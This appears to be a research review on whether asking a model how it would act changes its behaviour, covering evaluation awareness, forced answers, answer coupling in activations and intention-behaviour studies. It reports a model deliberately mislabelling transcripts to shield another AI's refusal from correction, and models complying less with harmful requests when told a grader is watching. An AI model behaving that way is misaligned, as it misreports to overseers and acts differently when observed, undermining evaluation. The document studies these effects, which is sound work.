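The question "Would you abandon a correct answer because a user objected?" reveals that the answer was correct and suggests that the objection was a poor reason to change it. A model may follow that hint as if it were an instruction. Small changes in a prompt can have very large effects even if they don't tell the model what to do. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models had to label transcripts where another AI had refused an operator's instruction, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt stated that transcripts with this label would be used to discourage similar behaviour in future models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When the prompt attached that consequence to the label "compliant" instead, it gave the wrong label in 3.3%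 of calls. The transcripts and the correct label were the same in both conditions. The researchers had picked transcripts that Claude models were likely to care about, so the size of this difference isn't typical.

An experimenter can test whether the question's wording hints at how to act by reversing the hint. One version could describe giving way as weakness, and another as a healthy willingness to reconsider. If the model gives way less after the first and more after the second, regardless of what it predicts, the wording is influencing how it acts.

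Asking a model how it would act may also lead it to recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). If models behave better when they recognise a test, the question can reduce bad behaviour even if the model's answer has no effect.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests and used another language model to judge whether each reply complied. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and 13.2% of the requests when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response. On harmless requests that were identical in every condition, the measured rates differed by an average of 0.14 percentage points, so noise in the set-up can't explain the fall of nearly 5 points.

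It is less clear that recognising a test caused the fall. When the added text instead stated that the situation was real, compliance fell slightly further, to 12.2%. Both additions may have made the request seem more serious. An academic framing left the average at 18.1%, so extra text alone was not enough to cause the fall. The averages also hide a lot of variation. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing differed significantly from the plain requests, but the largest drop for a single model was 44.3 points. The scoring method also mattered. When Nayan and colleagues searched the replies for keywords instead of using a judge, compliance fell by only about half a point after a grader was mentioned.

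*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that telling models they are being evaluated can reduce bias. The researchers asked models for estimates, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Many models shifted their estimates towards the side that would lead to a donation. Adding a sentence at the start of the prompt, saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour, greatly reduced this bias in almost all the models tested and nearly eliminated it in Claude Opus 4.7. The sentence didn't ask for a prediction or a promise, so a question about future behaviour might have a similar effect merely by revealing the test.

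*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes two studies with different results. Schoen and colleagues added or removed thoughts about being tested in models' written reasoning, and this changed how often the models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes in open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. Differences in the models or tasks might explain the different results. Telling a model about a test also differs from the model writing that it suspects one, and an experimenter's question is closer to telling it.

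A model's behavior may also depend on what the test appears to measure. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. This is a correlation, since the requests that prompted each thought may have differed. Still, asking a model beforehand whether it would give way could make an exam look like a test of character rather than knowledge.

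Experimenters can't solve the problem by discarding runs in which the model mentions a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs that six open-weight models recognised tests, both in their text and in their internal activity. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity could partly distinguish test prompts from ordinary chats, but at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts contained no sign of awareness. Replies that mentioned a test were hardly more likely than others to come from prompts the classifier rated as test-like. The classifier may have partly detected formatting, because its test prompts came from standard benchmarks and its ordinary ones from real chats. Nayan and colleagues found that several models seemed good at recognising tests but did no better than chance once format and purpose varied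 independently. Either way, a transcript that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model didn't respond to one.

The generic-agent control helps more, because a question about AI assistants in general reveals the test about as much as a question about the model itself. Comparing the two removes most of the confound, and comparing two forced answers removes almost all of it. An arm that simply tells the model it is being tested would measure the effect of that knowledge alone. None of these arms can help if the exam already looks like a test in the baseline. The question would then have less to reveal, and the experiment could underestimate the question's effect on a model that doesn't suspect a test.

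### Free answers and forced answers

Without forced answers, runs in which the model said it would hold can differ from runs in which it said it would cave, even if the answer had no effect. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half the exam questions are easy and half are hard. On easy questions, the model says it would hold in 90% of runs and caves in 10%, whatever it said. On hard ones, it says it would hold in 10% of runs and caves in 70%, again whatever it said. Across all runs, it caves in 16% of those where it said it would hold and in 64% of those where it said it would cave. This 48-point gap arises because most of the runs where it said it would hold had easy questions and most of the others had hard ones.

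The experimenter can avoid this problem by comparing only runs with exactly the same text before the answer. Chance alone then decides which answer the model gives, so comparing runs with different answers is almost as good as assigning the answers. However, a model that answers freely usually gives reasons too, and "I would hold, because a user's confidence is not evidence" may have more influence than "I would hold". In practice, many models give the same answer nearly every time, which leaves too few runs with the other answer to compare.

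Forcing the answer solves this but can produce conversations that would never happen otherwise. If a model says "I would hold" in 999 of 1,000 free runs, a forced "I would cave" shows how it reacts to an answer it almost never gives. The statement effect may then be large but have little bearing on ordinary conversations that include the question. Experimenters should therefore report how often the model gives each answer when it is free to choose. If one answer is very rare, they can compare a forced version of the common answer with the neutral "Understood". This comparison is more relevant to what happens when someone asks the question.

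Forced answers also have fixed wording. A statement effect found with "I would hold" might not appear with "I'd probably stick with it", so testing several wordings of each answer is better than testing one.

### Which runs count, and for how much

If a model shows a behaviour in none or all of its runs without being asked about it first, asking can move the measured rate in only one direction. Lynch and colleagues ran each of their main scenarios 20 times per model. In a scenario where a company founder is covering up fraud, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tampered with records in 0 of 20 runs and DeepSeek V4 in 20 of 20. The interval formula from the worked example fails for both results because it gives a width of zero. Lynch and colleagues used Wilson intervals, which don't have this defect. For 0 of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 16%, so the true rate might be well above zero.

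One remedy is to choose scenarios with a baseline rate near the middle. The experimenter should pick them using trial runs and then measure the baseline again, because some scenarios will have landed in the middle by luck. Another is to look at the probabilities behind the answers. Armstrong recorded the log-odds of "yes", which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". If the probability of giving way rises from 0.1% to 1%, 400 runs per arm would probably contain no cases before and about four after, which is hard to distinguish from chance. In log-odds, this is a shift of 2.3, compared with 0.5 for the fall from 40% to 28% in the worked example. The method only works if the behaviour is expressed in one or a few tokens, such as the letter of an exam answer, and if the experimenter can see the probabilities the model assigns to them.

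Some runs end without a usable result, and asking a model how it would act may change how many do. Lynch and colleagues first measured a mislabelling rate of 50.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 because some of its reasoning hit the length limit before it gave a label. With a higher limit, the rate was 74.4%. If asking makes a model reason for longer, more runs could hit such a limit, and the behaviour would seem to have become rarer.

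A model can also switch to a third kind of response. When Lynch and colleagues defined the labels more strictly, the share of calls in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, but it gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it declined to give one. In the exam, a model asked beforehand whether it would give way might answer "it could be either" after the objection. Counting that answer as standing firm would exaggerate the benefit of asking, so such replies need their own category.

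Many runs of one conversation can give a false sense of precision. At temperature 0, 400 runs are in principle 400 copies of one result. At higher temperatures the runs differ, but they still only show how the model handles that conversation. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8's labels come from 90 calls per condition on just 18 transcripts. Lynch and colleagues calculated their intervals over the 90 calls, so the intervals indicate how much the rates would vary with more calls on the same transcripts. The rates could vary much more across new transcripts.

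In the worked example, suppose that the 400 runs in each arm consist of 20 runs on each of 20 exam questions, with different exam questions in each arm. Suppose also that 20% of the variation in giving way comes from differences between exam questions, a share that statisticians call the intraclass correlation, ρ. With m runs per question, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than for independent runs by a factor of

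1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8

The 400 runs then give about as much information as 83 independent ones. The interval for the question effect widens to between −26 and +2 percentage points, which includes zero.

Using the same exam questions in every arm avoids much of this loss. The experimenter can calculate the difference between asked and unasked runs for each exam question and treat the 20 differences as the data. Each exam question's difficulty then cancels out, and the interval depends on how much the effect of asking varies from one exam question to the next. A cluster bootstrap does something similar for more complicated designs. Armstrong, who had 30 ordered pairs of questions about each entity, such as chess, repeatedly drew whole entities at random, each with all its pairs, and recalculated the results every time.

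## How a model's earlier answer shifts its next one

Forcing a model to say "I would hold" can change its behaviour only if its later output depends on its earlier turns. Armstrong tested this dependence with pairs of yes/no questions. None of the questions is about the model's own conduct, but the experiment isolates the influence of a single earlier answer.

### The coupling between two answers

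In one conversation, the user asks "Is chess a sport?", the model's answer is forced to be "Yes", and the user then asks "Is chess physically demanding?" A second conversation is identical except that the forced answer is "No". Armstrong checked that the two differ in exactly one token.

The study measures the effect on the second answer in log-odds. If p is the probability of "yes" and "no" is the only alternative, these are

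ℓ = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds are 0 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely, 1 when "yes" has a probability of 73%, about 3 at 95% and about 4.6 at 99%. They are negative when "no" is more likely. Log-odds suit this experiment because the models were often nearly certain. Instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow instructions and chat, gave one answer with a probability of at least 99% in about two thirds of cases when they got the second question on its own.

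The coupling of two questions, q₁ and q₂, is the shift in the log-odds of the second answer when the first answer, a₁, changes from "No" to "Yes":

κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = No)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model asked whether chess is physically demanding answers "Yes" with a probability of 30% after an earlier "Yes" and 10% after an earlier "No". The log-odds are ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 and ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20, so the coupling, which is the difference between them, is 1.35. "No" is still the more likely answer in both cases, but an earlier "Yes" makes another "Yes" more likely than an earlier "No" does.

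A coupling can also be negative. If the second question is "Is chess mainly a hobby?" and the probability of "yes" is 50% after a first answer of "Yes" and 75% after a first answer of "No", the coupling is 0 − 1.10 = −1.10. This is not inconsistent, since someone who counts chess as a sport may well be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby.

The full experiment covered 120 entities, 30 each from activities, foods, animals and social groups such as politicians or nurses. The same six questions applied to every entity in a category, which gave 3,600 ordered pairs of questions. The 22 models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. Nineteen were instruction-tuned and three were base models, which have only learned to predict text. In the main version, the system prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey.

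Changing the first answer moved the probability of "yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models. In the remaining model, the smallest Qwen3, it moved by 71 points.

The direction of the shift is more surprising than its size. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling, so a "yes" usually made a later "yes" less likely. Consistency explains some of this, as with sports and hobbies or fruits and vegetables, but it can't explain all of it. Five of the six questions about social groups ask about something favourable, such as whether most politicians are honest, trustworthy or competent, and a consistent respondent who says yes to one should be more likely to say yes to the others. Pairs of these favourable questions make up about a sixth of the whole set, but in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 only 12% of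 all pairs had a positive coupling. In some of the favourable pairs, a favourable first answer must therefore have made a favourable second answer less likely. Armstrong calls the effect "self-commitment", but a coupling shows only that one answer influenced another, not that the two agree.

### One direction inside the model

To find out how the first answer affects the second, Armstrong looked at the models' activations. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to process that token and the ones after it. Each list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the difference between two lists is a direction in that space.

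Subtracting the activations at a forced "No" from those at a forced "Yes" to the same question gives what the study calls the question's commitment direction:

d = h(Yes) − h(No)

Here h stands for the activations at the answer token in one layer. Pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have higher coupling, with a rank correlation between 0.43 and 0.85, depending on the model. The correlation was still 0.27 to 0.68 after controlling for similarity in the questions' wording and in the model's activations just before it answered.

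Averaging over many questions gives one shared direction per model. Armstrong then used ablation, which means removing part of a model's internal activity to see what stops working. Armstrong measured how far the activations extended along the shared direction at every token in a band of layers, and reset that amount to its average in ordinary text, leaving everything else unchanged. Suppose a toy model has just two activations, (3, 1) after "Yes" and (−2, 1) after "No". The shared direction runs along the first number, whose average in ordinary text is 0.5. Ablation turns both pairs into (0.5, 1), so later layers receive the same activations in both conversations.

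In the real models, ablating the shared direction left at most 17% of the coupling, even when the analysis split the pairs by how certain the model was. In the instruction-tuned models, ablating a random direction left 75% to 106%. Most of the first answer's influence therefore depends on a single direction, which is the same whether the topic is chess, tomatoes or politicians.

That direction also affects answers when there is no earlier answer in the conversation, so it shouldn't be thought of as the place where a model stores its commitments. Ablating it at every token damaged some models' ability to predict ordinary text, and leaving the first token alone prevented most of this damage. Even with that change, three of the smaller models gave different answers to between 22% and 40% of questions asked on their own. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general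 disposition to say yes or no.

The direction's effect also differs between models. Adding a fixed amount of it to the "No" conversation should push the second answer towards "yes". Instead, it pushed the answer towards "no" for 0% to 21% of questions in the three base models, and for 14% to 49% in their instruction-tuned versions. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on one of the same base models, this happened for 96% of questions. Three matched pairs of models are limited evidence about instruction tuning in general.

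Changing the system prompt alone can have a similar effect. The share of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's pairs with a positive coupling rose from 12% to 81% when the prompt described it as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent. In the five other models that Armstrong tested with both prompts, the share changed by at most about 17 points. An evaluator who finds a statement effect under one system prompt therefore can't assume it has the same sign under another.

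Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, ten attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) could account for the entire coupling between the earlier answer and the next one. In the models with 70 billion weights or more, the ten most important heads accounted for only 28% to 40% of it.

### Whether it matters whose answer it was

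Armstrong always placed the first answer in the model's own turn, so the results don't show whether the same word from a user would have influenced the model as much. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) varied what a model could see of its first answer and who had supposedly given it.

The researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. In a second message, they described another language model, gave its supposed accuracy and asked Gemma for a final answer. They had invented this adviser, so they could make it agree with Gemma, disagree or give no answer. Gemma could still see its own first answer in half of the conditions, while in the others the researchers replaced it with "xx" and told Gemma that they had done so.

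Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden from it and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never changed a visible answer, but the averages imply that it changed a hidden one about one time in eight. Some of those changes came from random sampling at temperature 1, and showing Gemma its first answer prevented these too.

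OpenAI's o1-preview behaved similarly, with rates of 42.6% for hidden answers and 18.1% for visible ones. GPT-4o almost never changed a visible answer when the adviser was silent. But when the adviser disagreed, it changed 83.8% of visible answers, only slightly less than the 87.9% it changed when they were hidden.

In the exam where a user objects to the model's answer, that first answer is always visible to the model when the objection arrives. If seeing it makes the model more likely to stick to it, the baseline already includes that effect. Asking the model in advance how it would act therefore has an effect only if it changes behaviour beyond that baseline.

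When Gemma saw its own answer, its confidence in that answer, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities of the two options, rose by 21 percentage points. The answer came from the same model and added no new information, so seeing it shouldn't have changed Gemma's confidence if that confidence depended only on evidence about latitudes. Kumaran and colleagues call this effect a choice-supportive bias, after a similar bias in people.

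They also checked whether Gemma was simply copying the answer it saw. They used an easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even, and sometimes replaced Gemma's correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the visible answer in 74.5% of cases when it was wrong and in 8.8% when it was Gemma's own correct answer. A forced answer may therefore have little influence if the model can easily tell it is wrong. In another check, the cities were fictitious and the prompt listed all their latitudes. Gemma still changed fewer visible answers (17.2%) than hidden ones (33.2%), so the bias doesn't arise just because text in the context outweighs knowledge in the weights.

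To test whether authorship mattered, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so seeing it no longer made a clear difference. The researchers list changes only to the user's second message, which suggests that the answer itself stayed in the model's turn. If so, telling Gemma that the answer wasn't its own was enough to cancel the effect.

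This is the opposite of what we would expect if Gemma were weighing evidence, since another model's opinion is more informative than a repetition of Gemma's own. But besides changing the answer's author, the new message said that the other model's accuracy was unknown and asked Gemma whether to change that model's answer instead of its own. Gemma readily followed the adviser, whose accuracy it knew, so not knowing the other model's accuracy may explain part of the result.

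Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, compared three supposed authors. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm, and had them answer on a scale from 1 to 7. They then presented each dilemma again with a claim that someone had previously chosen a particular position, always one that the model had not favoured. They counted the model as adopting this position if it now gave it a higher probability than its original favourite. In the three models that they class as older, the supposed author mattered a lot:

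| Model | Position attributed to the model itself | To the user | To another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |

All five newer models still adopted more positions when the prompt attributed them to the model itself than to another AI, but the gap shrank to between 5 and 27 percentage points. Wang and Koch connect the change with efforts to reduce sycophancy. Another possible reason is that the prompt falsely described the position as the model's earlier answer, and more capable models may give less weight to a claim that nothing else in the conversation supports. An answer in the model's own turn is part of the conversation, so it might still strongly influence the newer models.

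The claim about the model itself began "Note that your previous answer was". Wang and Koch tested the effects of "Note that" and "your" separately in four models, using 20 of the dilemmas. Across the four models, removing "your" clearly reduced how often they adopted the position, while removing only "Note that" made no significant difference. But the results varied by model. GPT-4o adopted the position in 80.6% of cases with both phrases, 24.2% with only "your" and 13.3% with only "Note that", while neither had much effect on GPT-5.4.

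After a counterargument, GPT-4o still favoured the planted position in about 24% of the cases where it had adopted it, with no clear difference between the authors named in the prompt. This comparison is flawed because GPT-4o adopted far fewer positions from another AI, and those were probably easier for it to accept. The counterargument also came in a separate call that repeated the claim about the earlier answer, so the result shows how well that claim withstands an argument, not whether a model sticks to a position after adopting it.

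### Agreeing with oneself or continuing a speaker

Kumaran and colleagues attribute their result to a drive for self-consistency. It may have a simpler explanation that doesn't require the model to prefer its own answers. Speakers in human text are mostly consistent, so a model that continues such text should predict that someone who has just answered "b" will answer "b" again, no matter who actually wrote the first "b".

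Attributing the first answer to another model doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, because a model that is continuing one speaker should also rely less on what a different speaker said. This account also changes how to interpret Gemma's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities of the token after "My final answer is:". If a speaker seems consistent, the probability of a repeated answer rises, even if the model has no more reason to think that the latitude is right.

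Relying on an earlier answer can be reasonable for moral dilemmas. The aim is to elicit the model's own judgement, and its earlier answer is better evidence of that judgement than another AI's answer.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, provide evidence that activations depend on the role that a model is playing. In Gemma 3 27B, they identified a direction that separates true from false answers to yes/no questions. They wanted it to track more than what the model was about to say, so they included conversations in which the user declares an "opposite day" and the model gives wrong answers on purpose. They then measured how well the direction separated the two answers to each question in a set:

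margin = Σ [score(true answer) − score(false answer)]

A positive margin means that true answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that false answers do.

The researchers gave Gemma conversations it hadn't written and presented the model's side as its own. One was about whether the model is conscious. In another, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in some Indian traditions) and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative. Gemma's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts only fell from 99% to 95%. Gemma's activations changed in a similar way when it wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation, so it made little difference whether Gemma had written the replies.

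In a script where two language models argue about whether they are conscious, the margin went back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. It changed much less after science-fiction stories, even though these also appeared in Gemma's own turn, as replies to a user who had asked for a story. This difference would make sense if Gemma distinguishes a speaker making a claim from one telling a story. A simple tendency to agree with whatever is in its own turn would not predict it.

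Lampinen and colleagues also interpret their results as role play. They tested only a few conversations and measured activations after an answer had been given, so they can't show that these activations cause the answers. As in Armstrong's study, the effect of changing activations depended on context. Pushing them in the same direction sometimes had opposite effects on behaviour at different points in a conversation. The researchers say they can't rule out that asking a question itself shifts the activations, for example by changing the role the model is playing.

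Overall, the idea that models continue a speaker explains more of the evidence than the idea that they agree with themselves. Models also stay consistent with a word that an experimenter inserted, a script that somebody else wrote and a false claim containing "your", all of which the text presents as coming from the speaker whose turn is next. Neither idea readily explains why "yes" so often makes a later "yes" less likely, or why a new system prompt reverses this in one model. Models may have learned to mix yes and no answers in surveys, but this is only a guess.

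A small change to Armstrong's experiment could help decide between the two accounts. Before the second question, the user could announce that a different survey respondent will answer it. The coupling between the answers should shrink if the model is continuing as a particular speaker, but stay about the same if it is responding to whatever text is in its own turn. Similarly, an advance statement such as "I would hold" may influence a model more when it directly answers a question than when a character says it in a story.

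### From answers to actions

These experiments all measure one-word judgements or choices without consequences. The models gave opinions about chess, chose latitudes and rated hypothetical dilemmas. An agent deciding whether to delete a file also has to take account of instructions, tool outputs and the demands of the task, so its earlier statement may affect its decision much less.

The earlier and later answers are also more alike than a model's statement about how it would act and what it then does. Gemma's final answer either repeats its first or replaces it. Armstrong's second question is new but asks for the same kind of judgement about the same thing. "I would hold" describes behaviour, and a model can write it and still give way when the user objects, without explicitly repeating or contradicting what it wrote. Showing that one answer influences another therefore doesn't establish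 that a statement will influence an action.

In Armstrong's design, the second question immediately follows the first answer, so the results can't show whether the influence fades over a long conversation. Reasoning was also switched off in the Qwen3 models where it is optional. Models that reason before responding might rely less on their earlier answers. However, o1-preview, which reasons first, still changed visible answers much less often than hidden ones.

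## Stated intentions and conduct within and across conversations

Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether a model's stated intentions correspond to its actions. They used questionnaires to ask 11 models what they intended to do in four tasks, then had them perform the tasks. They ran every combination with the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation, and again with them in separate conversations. The models included Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All 11 date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

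### The questionnaires and the tasks

The questionnaires follow the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. It holds that what people do depends largely on what they intend. Their intention depends on whether they think the behaviour is a good idea (attitude), whether they feel that others expect it of them (subjective norm), and whether they believe they can do it (perceived behavioural control). The questions have to specify the action, its target, the context and the time. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, while broad personality traits rarely correlate with specific acts at more than 0.20.

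Each questionnaire named a policy, and the model rated 13 statements about it from 1 to 7. In the card game, for example, one statement began "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" and specified the next 20 rounds of the game. In other runs, the same statements referred to a gain-seeking strategy. Each task had two such policies:

| Task | What the model did | Policies in the questionnaires |
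|---|---|---|
| Card game | Chose how many of 32 cards to flip in each of 20 rounds, where a loss card wipes out the round's gains | Loss-averse, or gain-seeking |
| Sycophancy | Judged 52 moral dilemmas, and judged each again after the user suggested the opposite answer | Independent judgement, or deferring to the user when uncertain |
| Honesty | Answered 30 knowledge questions and rated its confidence in each answer twice | Calibrated confidence (matching how often it is right), or stable confidence |
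| Implicit bias | Assigned words such as "joy" and "violence" to one of two social groups | Unbiased sorting, or fast and intuitive sorting |

The questionnaire prompt told the model to answer as a participant in a behavioural study and not to mention being an AI, so the ratings may describe an imagined participant rather than the model.

### How closely intentions and behaviour agreed

Kocielnik and colleagues scored behaviour by how well it fitted the policy in the questionnaire. For each model and task, they correlated these scores with the ratings across runs with both policies, then averaged the correlations over the models.

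| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The honesty figures use attitude ratings, and the others use intention ratings. The correlation for sycophancy fell by 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.69), which is much too large a fall to be due to chance. The fall for the card game could easily be due to chance, and that correlation was weak to begin with.

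The averages combine models with very different results. With all four tasks combined, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5's fell slightly, from 0.75 in the same conversation to 0.65 in separate ones, while Llama's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B went from 0.72 to −0.14. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a correlation of −0.53 even in the same conversation. Even the result for honesty depends on a few models. In separate conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of at least 0.86, while seven of the other eight had 0.15 or less.

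Excluding implicit bias, the average correlation within the same conversation was 0.40, which Kocielnik and colleagues describe as human-level. The comparison is loose because the human figure comes from comparing different people, while the model figure comes from comparing runs of one model under two policies. Scoring by policy can also produce a high correlation without any change in behaviour.

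Suppose a model rates its intention to use independent judgement at 6 and its intention to defer at 3, then never gives way to the user, whichever questionnaire it got. Its behaviour scores 1 for fitting the independence policy and 0 for fitting the deference policy. The higher rating goes with the higher score, so the correlation is +1, even though the model acted the same way in every run. If it gives the same ratings in a separate conversation but always gives way in the task, the scores swap and the correlation is −1.

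Real runs are less extreme, but Kocielnik and colleagues found that the results for sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias formed two clusters, one for each policy. The card game was the only task in which ratings and behaviour also rose and fell together within each policy.

This may also explain the negative correlation for implicit bias. A model would get a negative correlation, even without any attempt to suppress bias, if it agreed more with unbiased sorting than with intuitive sorting and produced the same stereotyped pairings after both questionnaires. Kocielnik and colleagues instead compare the correlation to a pattern in people, who sometimes show more bias when they try hard to suppress it. When the researchers compared the changes in intention and raw bias between the two policies, the correlation was slightly positive (0.16).

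### What changed between conversations

To find out why the link for sycophancy disappeared, Kocielnik and colleagues correlated the ratings from the same-session runs with those from the separate-session runs, and did the same for behaviour. For sycophancy, the correlation was 0.59 for the ratings and −0.02 for the behaviour. The models rated themselves similarly in both cases but behaved differently depending on whether the questionnaire was still in context. For implicit bias, the behaviour correlated at 0.98. Ratings were less stable for the card game, correlating at only 0.23.

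The correlation for sycophantic behaviour was close to −0.9 or lower in three models: Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. These models were rarely sycophantic when the questionnaire was in context, but usually were when it was not.

The study's appendices also report average behaviour, which shows the effect more directly than the correlations do. In separate sessions, the model performed the task with no questionnaire in its context, so these runs can serve as a baseline. Kocielnik and colleagues also ran the tasks after the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire. Its 44 statements cover broad traits such as agreeableness and don't mention the tasks or the policies.

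| Questionnaire in context | Share of dilemmas where the model gave way | Cards flipped per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 8.9 |
| Big Five | 17% | 13.2 |
| Independent judgement / loss-averse strategy | 0% | 8.1 |
| Deferring when uncertain / gain-seeking strategy | 43% | 18.9 |

These are averages over 11 models, and the size of the change varied widely between models. Still, an evaluator who began with the questionnaire about independent judgement would have found almost no sycophancy in models that otherwise gave way more than half the time.

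The loss-averse questionnaire hardly changed how the models played the card game, which suggests that they already played cautiously without it. The gain-seeking questionnaire more than doubled the number of cards they flipped.

For honesty, the models' two confidence ratings for the same answer differed more after any questionnaire. On a common scale, the average difference was 0.16 without a questionnaire, 0.29 after the Big Five and 0.49 after either policy questionnaire. This comparison is rough because the runs with and without a questionnaire used slightly different measures. The implicit bias score barely changed, from 0.91 without a questionnaire to 0.86 after the Big Five.

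In the sycophancy test, models deferred to the user 43% of the time when first asked about deferring, and 55% of the time when not asked. If they had simply followed the policy in the questionnaire, the rate should have gone up. Compared with the Big Five questionnaire, however, the policy questionnaires did shift behavior in the expected directions. The deference questionnaire raised the rate by 26 percentage points, and the independence questionnaire lowered it by 17. In the card game, the gain-seeking questionnaire added 5.7 cards and the loss-averse one removed 5.1.

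This suggests that answering any questionnaire made the models less likely to give way and more willing to take risks, and that the policy then pushed their behaviour in its own direction. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports make traits and values salient in the context. But the Big Five questionnaire also adds a lot of text and asks the model to describe itself as a study participant. Without a filler arm, we can't tell which of these matters.

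### Wording or commitment

The policy questionnaires changed behaviour, but this doesn't show that the models committed themselves to anything. The experimenters wrote every statement of intention, and the model only gave each one a numerical rating. All 13 statements named the policy, and the ones about subjective norms stated that others expected the model to follow it, which comes close to an instruction. A model could adopt the policy just from reading it 13 times, whatever ratings it gave.

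The ratings and the behaviour changed by very different amounts, though we might expect similar changes if the effect on behaviour came through the ratings. In the sycophancy task, switching from one policy to the other changed behaviour by an average of 7.5 standard deviations and the ratings of attitude by only 0.92. The first figure is so large partly because many models acted almost identically in every run with the same questionnaire, which makes the standard deviation very small. In the implicit bias task, the models rated the two policies very differently, by 2.98 standard deviations, but their behaviour changed by only 0.73.

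Kocielnik and colleagues also paired the runs that had the same settings but opposite policies, and tested whether a larger difference in stated intention went with a larger difference in behaviour. For sycophancy, the correlation was −0.02, with a 95% interval of −0.14 to +0.09. Models did give way less after the independence questionnaire, but the size of the change was unrelated to how much their stated intentions differed. This counts against commitment as the explanation, though not decisively, because almost no model gave way after the independence questionnaire, which left little variation in behaviour there to correlate with the ratings.

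In the card game, the same check gave a correlation of 0.46, with an interval of 0.36 to 0.54. This is the study's best evidence that a model's stated intentions are related to what it does next. It doesn't show that the rating influenced the play, because a model that responds strongly to the words "gain-seeking strategy" may both rate that strategy higher and flip more cards.

The study lacks an arm that describes the policy without asking about it, which would show whether the wording alone is enough. The prompt could say that some participants in the study rely on independent judgement when they answer moral dilemmas, and then present the dilemmas. If models then gave way in close to 0% of cases, as they did after the questionnaire, neither the questions nor the ratings would be needed to explain the result. If they gave way in about 55% of cases, mentioning the policy would not be enough,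 and something about the questions or the answers must matter.

To separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the answers, an experimenter would also need to force the answers, for example to ratings of all 1s or all 7s. Kocielnik and colleagues tried neither, and they describe the link between self-report and behaviour as correlational, not causal.

### Broad traits and personas

The study followed up an earlier result by much of the same team. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, and tested them on similar tasks in separate sessions. They then checked whether each trait was associated with the behaviour it predicts in people, for example whether more agreeable models were more sycophantic. About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically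 significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3-235B was the only model that did clearly better than chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction.

That study used both broad questions and separate sessions, so either could explain its poor result. The 2026 experiment varied them independently. The Big Five Inventory predicted behavior poorly even when it shared a conversation with the task. The best correlations for the card game, sycophancy and honesty were only 0.06 to 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, 3 were significant, and chance alone would produce about 4. Specific questions didn't help most models either when they were asked in a separate conversation from the task.

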